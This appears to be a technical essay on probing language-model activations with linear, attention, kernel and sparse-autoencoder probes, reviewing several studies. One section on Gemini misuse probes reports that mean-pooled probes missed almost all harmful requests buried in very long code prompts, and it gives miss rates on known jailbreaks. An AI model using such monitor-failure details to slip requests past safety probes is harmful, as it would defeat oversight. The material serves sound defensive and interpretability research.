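A kernel probe scores a new activation h by comparing it with the training activations hᵢ. A common similarity measure is K(h, hᵢ) = exp(−γ‖h − hᵢ‖²), which is 1 for identical activations and falls towards 0 with distance. Examples labelled 1 mostly add to the score, and those labelled 0 mostly subtract from it. With a large γ, each example affects only the scores of nearby activations, and the probe can memorise any labelling of distinct points.

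An attention probe takes in a whole text. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, gave it the form in the table, with token weights

αₜ = exp(q·hₜ) / Σₛ exp(q·hₛ)

The attention probe learns two vectors, q for weighting tokens and v for scoring them. Suppose a text of 100 tokens has one decisive token with q·h = 6 and v·h = 4, and all the others have q·h = 0 and v·h = −1. The decisive token gets 80% of the weight, so the logit (with b = 0) is about 3.0, compared with −0.95 for a plain average. The score v·h is linear at every token, so the probe needs the concept to be linearly readable somewhere in the text, with some linear sign of where, but doesn't need it to have a nonlinear form.

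A sparse probe uses the features of a sparse autoencoder already trained without labels. Most of these features are zero on any given text. Kantamneni and colleagues computed the average value of each feature for the two classes, kept the k features whose averages differed most, and fitted logistic regression with an L1 penalty to those. They used k = 16 and k = 128, with autoencoders that had between about 16,000 and a million features. The probe is linear in the features but not in h, because each feature is zero below a threshold. Unlike those of a neural network probe, its nonlinear functions are not trained on the labels.

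### A small network on medical images

In *MedProb*, Nourbakhsh, Yang and Rios (2026) trained probes on models that take images as well as text. The probes were trained to predict the right answer to questions about medical images from the activation at the last token of the prompt. The main probe was logistic regression with one weight vector per answer option. As a check, they also trained a small neural network on the same activations.

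| Measure and probe | Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, logistic regression | 81.3% | 81.4% |
| Accuracy, small network | 80.9% | 81.6% |
| Macro-F1, logistic regression | 85.9% | 82.3% |
| Macro-F1, small network | 81.1% | 71.3% |

Macro-F1 averages a score over the answer classes, so rare answers count as much as common ones. The network's macro-F1 was clearly worse, which suggests that it handled the rarer answers badly. The accuracies are practically equal. The three test sets have 500, 415 and 263 questions, so each average has a standard error of more than a point.

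Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the relevant knowledge is largely linearly separable within one layer. Their results support a weaker claim, that a small network had no advantage over linear probes when trained on at most 1,000 examples per dataset. On one dataset, the linear probes were still gaining accuracy as the training set grew from 50 to 1,000 examples, and a network with many more parameters would normally need more data. They also attribute some of the linear probe's mistakes, such as failing to recognise congestive heart failure in a picture of a heart, to knowledge that the model holds in nonlinear form. The small network was an obvious way to test this explanation, and on average it did not improve on the linear probes.

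### An attention probe on a model's reasoning

The largest reported gap comes from *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which studied DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. The probes had to predict the model's final choice among four options from the activations up to some point in the reasoning. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of a widely used general-knowledge test.

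The attention probe was right 88.0% of the time, averaged over all positions in the text, and the linear probe 31.9%. Chance was about 28%.

Most of this gap probably comes from which tokens each probe could read, rather than from curved boundaries. The linear probe received a single token from an arbitrary point in the reasoning, while the attention probe could read every token up to that point. There is no reason to expect the model to encode its preferred answer at every token. Boppana and colleagues give the same explanation, which implies that the answer is linearly readable at certain tokens, since the attention probe reads each token with the same vector v.

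The linear probe was at a further disadvantage because the researchers trained it with settings they had tuned for the attention probe. Such settings can greatly affect accuracy. The attention probe's accuracy fell from 88.0% to 25.5% when they lowered its learning rate by a factor of 100. A fairer baseline would be a linear probe with settings tuned for it, applied to the average of the activations or to a deliberately chosen token.

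An attention probe trained on random labels as a control scored 28.2%. The paper takes this as evidence that the real probe reads out information instead of computing the answer, but any probe trained on random labels would score at chance on new questions, however powerful it is. The transfer test is better evidence, because the probe reached 67.8% without retraining on GPQA-Diamond, a set of much harder science questions. The probe also has at most two learned vectors per answer option, so it is hard to see how it could solve exam questions by itself.

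### Probes for misuse of Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* compares probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The researchers trained most of the probes only on short texts, but the probes had to work on texts unlike their training data, including prompts of up to about a million tokens with a harmful request buried in computer code. The weighted error in the table combines false alarms and misses across nine test sets.

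| Probe | Weighted error | Long attacks missed | Long harmless texts flagged | Known jailbreaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over tokens | 6.18% | 99.13% | 0.5% | 70.48% |
| Linear, highest moving average | 8.63% | 1.73% | 13.55% | 2.95% |
| Attention | 3.53% | 87.88% | 0.0% | 2.40% |
| Attention within short windows, highest window | 2.64% | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.41% |
| Attention, with long texts in training | 2.38% | 1.34% | 1.17% | 3.33% |

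The first two rows use the same kind of linear probe with the same training, but when the second probe is in use, it takes a moving average of the token scores along the text and keeps the highest value. That change, with a new threshold to match, cut the share of missed long attacks from 99% to 2%. Evidently the probe could already detect the harmful request, but averaging over a million tokens diluted the signal. The change also caused many more false alarms, including on 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security.

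Ordinary attention has a similar weakness. In the example above, the decisive token got 80% of the weight among 100 tokens. Among a million tokens, with the same numbers, it gets 0.04%, and the logit falls from 3.0 to −1.0. Applying attention separately within windows of ten tokens and keeping the highest window score solves this. Training on long texts also solves it, but was 22 times as expensive.

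The attention probes in this comparison also contain a small neural network that transforms each activation before the attention step, so the published results can't separate the network's effect from that of better pooling. On known jailbreaks, the linear probe with a moving average came within a point of the attention probes, so at least some of their advantage there comes from pooling. But the linear probe still raised too many false alarms, so pooling alone was not enough.

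### Sparse autoencoder features on 113 datasets

In the broadest comparison, Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes/no classification tasks, from spotting front-page headlines to detecting logical entailment, and trained probes on the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B. They tested whether it would help to add sparse probes on autoencoder features to five ordinary methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a small neural network. For each task, they picked the method with the best validation AUROC and recorded its test AUROC, once with the sparse probes among the candidates and once without.

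Sparse probes were selected on validation data in 14 of the 113 tasks, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers then tested conditions that might favour features with a readable meaning, such as few training examples, rare positives or wrong labels, and found no average improvement in any of them. On test data that differed from the training data, a plain logistic regression probe usually transferred better than a sparse one.

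Sparse probes are appealing because they rely on a few clean features, but a clean feature can be narrower than the concept. In one case, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99 but scored only 0.64 on French translations, because it doesn't respond to the French phrase.

Earlier work at Anthropic had reported a slight advantage for sparse probes. Kantamneni and colleagues found that the way the probes pooled tokens might explain it. When sparse probes used each feature's highest value over the whole text, they beat ordinary probes on the last token on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. When the ordinary probes used attention pooling, the figure fell to 8.7%. As with DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini, much of the apparent advantage came from a better choice of tokens.

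### How to interpret a gap

Before interpreting a performance gap between a logistic regression probe and a more expressive one, a researcher should check that both received the same tokens, that each had its own tuned settings, and that there were enough examples to train the larger probe. The researcher should also test pooling separately. If a linear probe with attention pooling performs as well as the more expressive probe, the concept is linearly readable at some tokens, and a curved boundary is unnecessary.

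If the gap persists on the same activation, there are several possible causes:

- The labels may combine two features, as in Othello. Other labels, or separate linear probes for each value of the second feature, may close the gap.
- The concept may occupy several dimensions, like the days of the week. A few linear probes for different parts of it, read together, may then do as well as the network.
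- The network may be computing the concept from simpler features. One sign of this is a linear probe that catches up a few layers later, which would mean that the model does the same computation in between. Another is that the network does nearly as well on control labels, or on a model with random weights.
- The model may really use a nonlinear form. This is the hardest to establish, because it takes an intervention along the curved representation, as in the original Othello work.

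A small neural network and logistic regression can reach the same accuracy even if the concept is partly encoded in a nonlinear form. If both reach 81%, the activation may lack the information needed to classify the other 19% of examples, or the network may have had too little data to learn to find it. When logistic regression is more accurate, the usual explanation is that the larger probe overfit its training data, which doesn't show whether the concept is encoded linearly.

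### Reading a boundary that bends

Logistic regression applies the same weight vector w to every activation. A researcher can therefore divide the logit by the length of w to get the distance from the boundary, convert w into an activation pattern, and steer the model by adding a single vector. These methods mostly don't work when the boundary is curved.

Two probes can fit the four exclusive-or points equally well and still have different decision boundaries. One has the logit −h₁h₂, and the other is a neural network with two hidden units and the logit 1 − |h₁ + h₂|. Both give the positives a logit of 1 and the negatives a logit of −1, so any loss computed from these logits is the same for both. The first probe's boundary consists of the two axes, while the second's is a pair of parallel lines with the "yes" region between them.

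| Activation | Probability from −h₁h₂ | Probability from 1 − abs(h₁ + h₂) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| (1, 1) | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| (0.4, 0.4) | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| (3, −1) | 0.95 | 0.27 |

Linear probes can disagree away from the training data too, but logistic regression with a ridge penalty has only one solution. A neural network's loss has many local minima, so two training runs with the same data and penalty can produce different boundaries. The Gemini researchers trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the one with the best validation score, which lowered the weighted error by 0.8 points on average.

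The direction that raises the score also depends on the activation. The logit −h₁h₂ rises fastest along (1, −1) at one positive example and along (−1, 1) at the other, so no single vector steers both. The average of these two directions is zero, as are the difference of class means and the covariance between the activation and the logit (which gives the pattern for a linear probe). An erasure method that equalises the class means would therefore remove nothing, and the concept would stay in the layer.

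Attention probes are easier to interpret than some other expressive probes. They still have the weight vector v, which a researcher can interpret as a filter, and their token weights show which words they relied on. The attention probes on DeepSeek-R1 were also well calibrated on both sets of questions, although a similar probe on OpenAI's GPT-OSS became overconfident on the harder set.

Sparse probes should be the easiest to interpret, because people can describe each feature. Kantamneni and colleagues found a feature that separated ChatGPT's text from human text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to full stops, which ended the AI texts in the dataset more often than the human ones. They found the same flaw with logistic regression by running the probe over 2.8 million tokens of ordinary text, where it scored punctuation highest.

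Automatic feature labels can be wrong. One feature picked out Italian places with an AUROC of 0.989, but its label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". A researcher who trusted the label would have discarded the feature as irrelevant.
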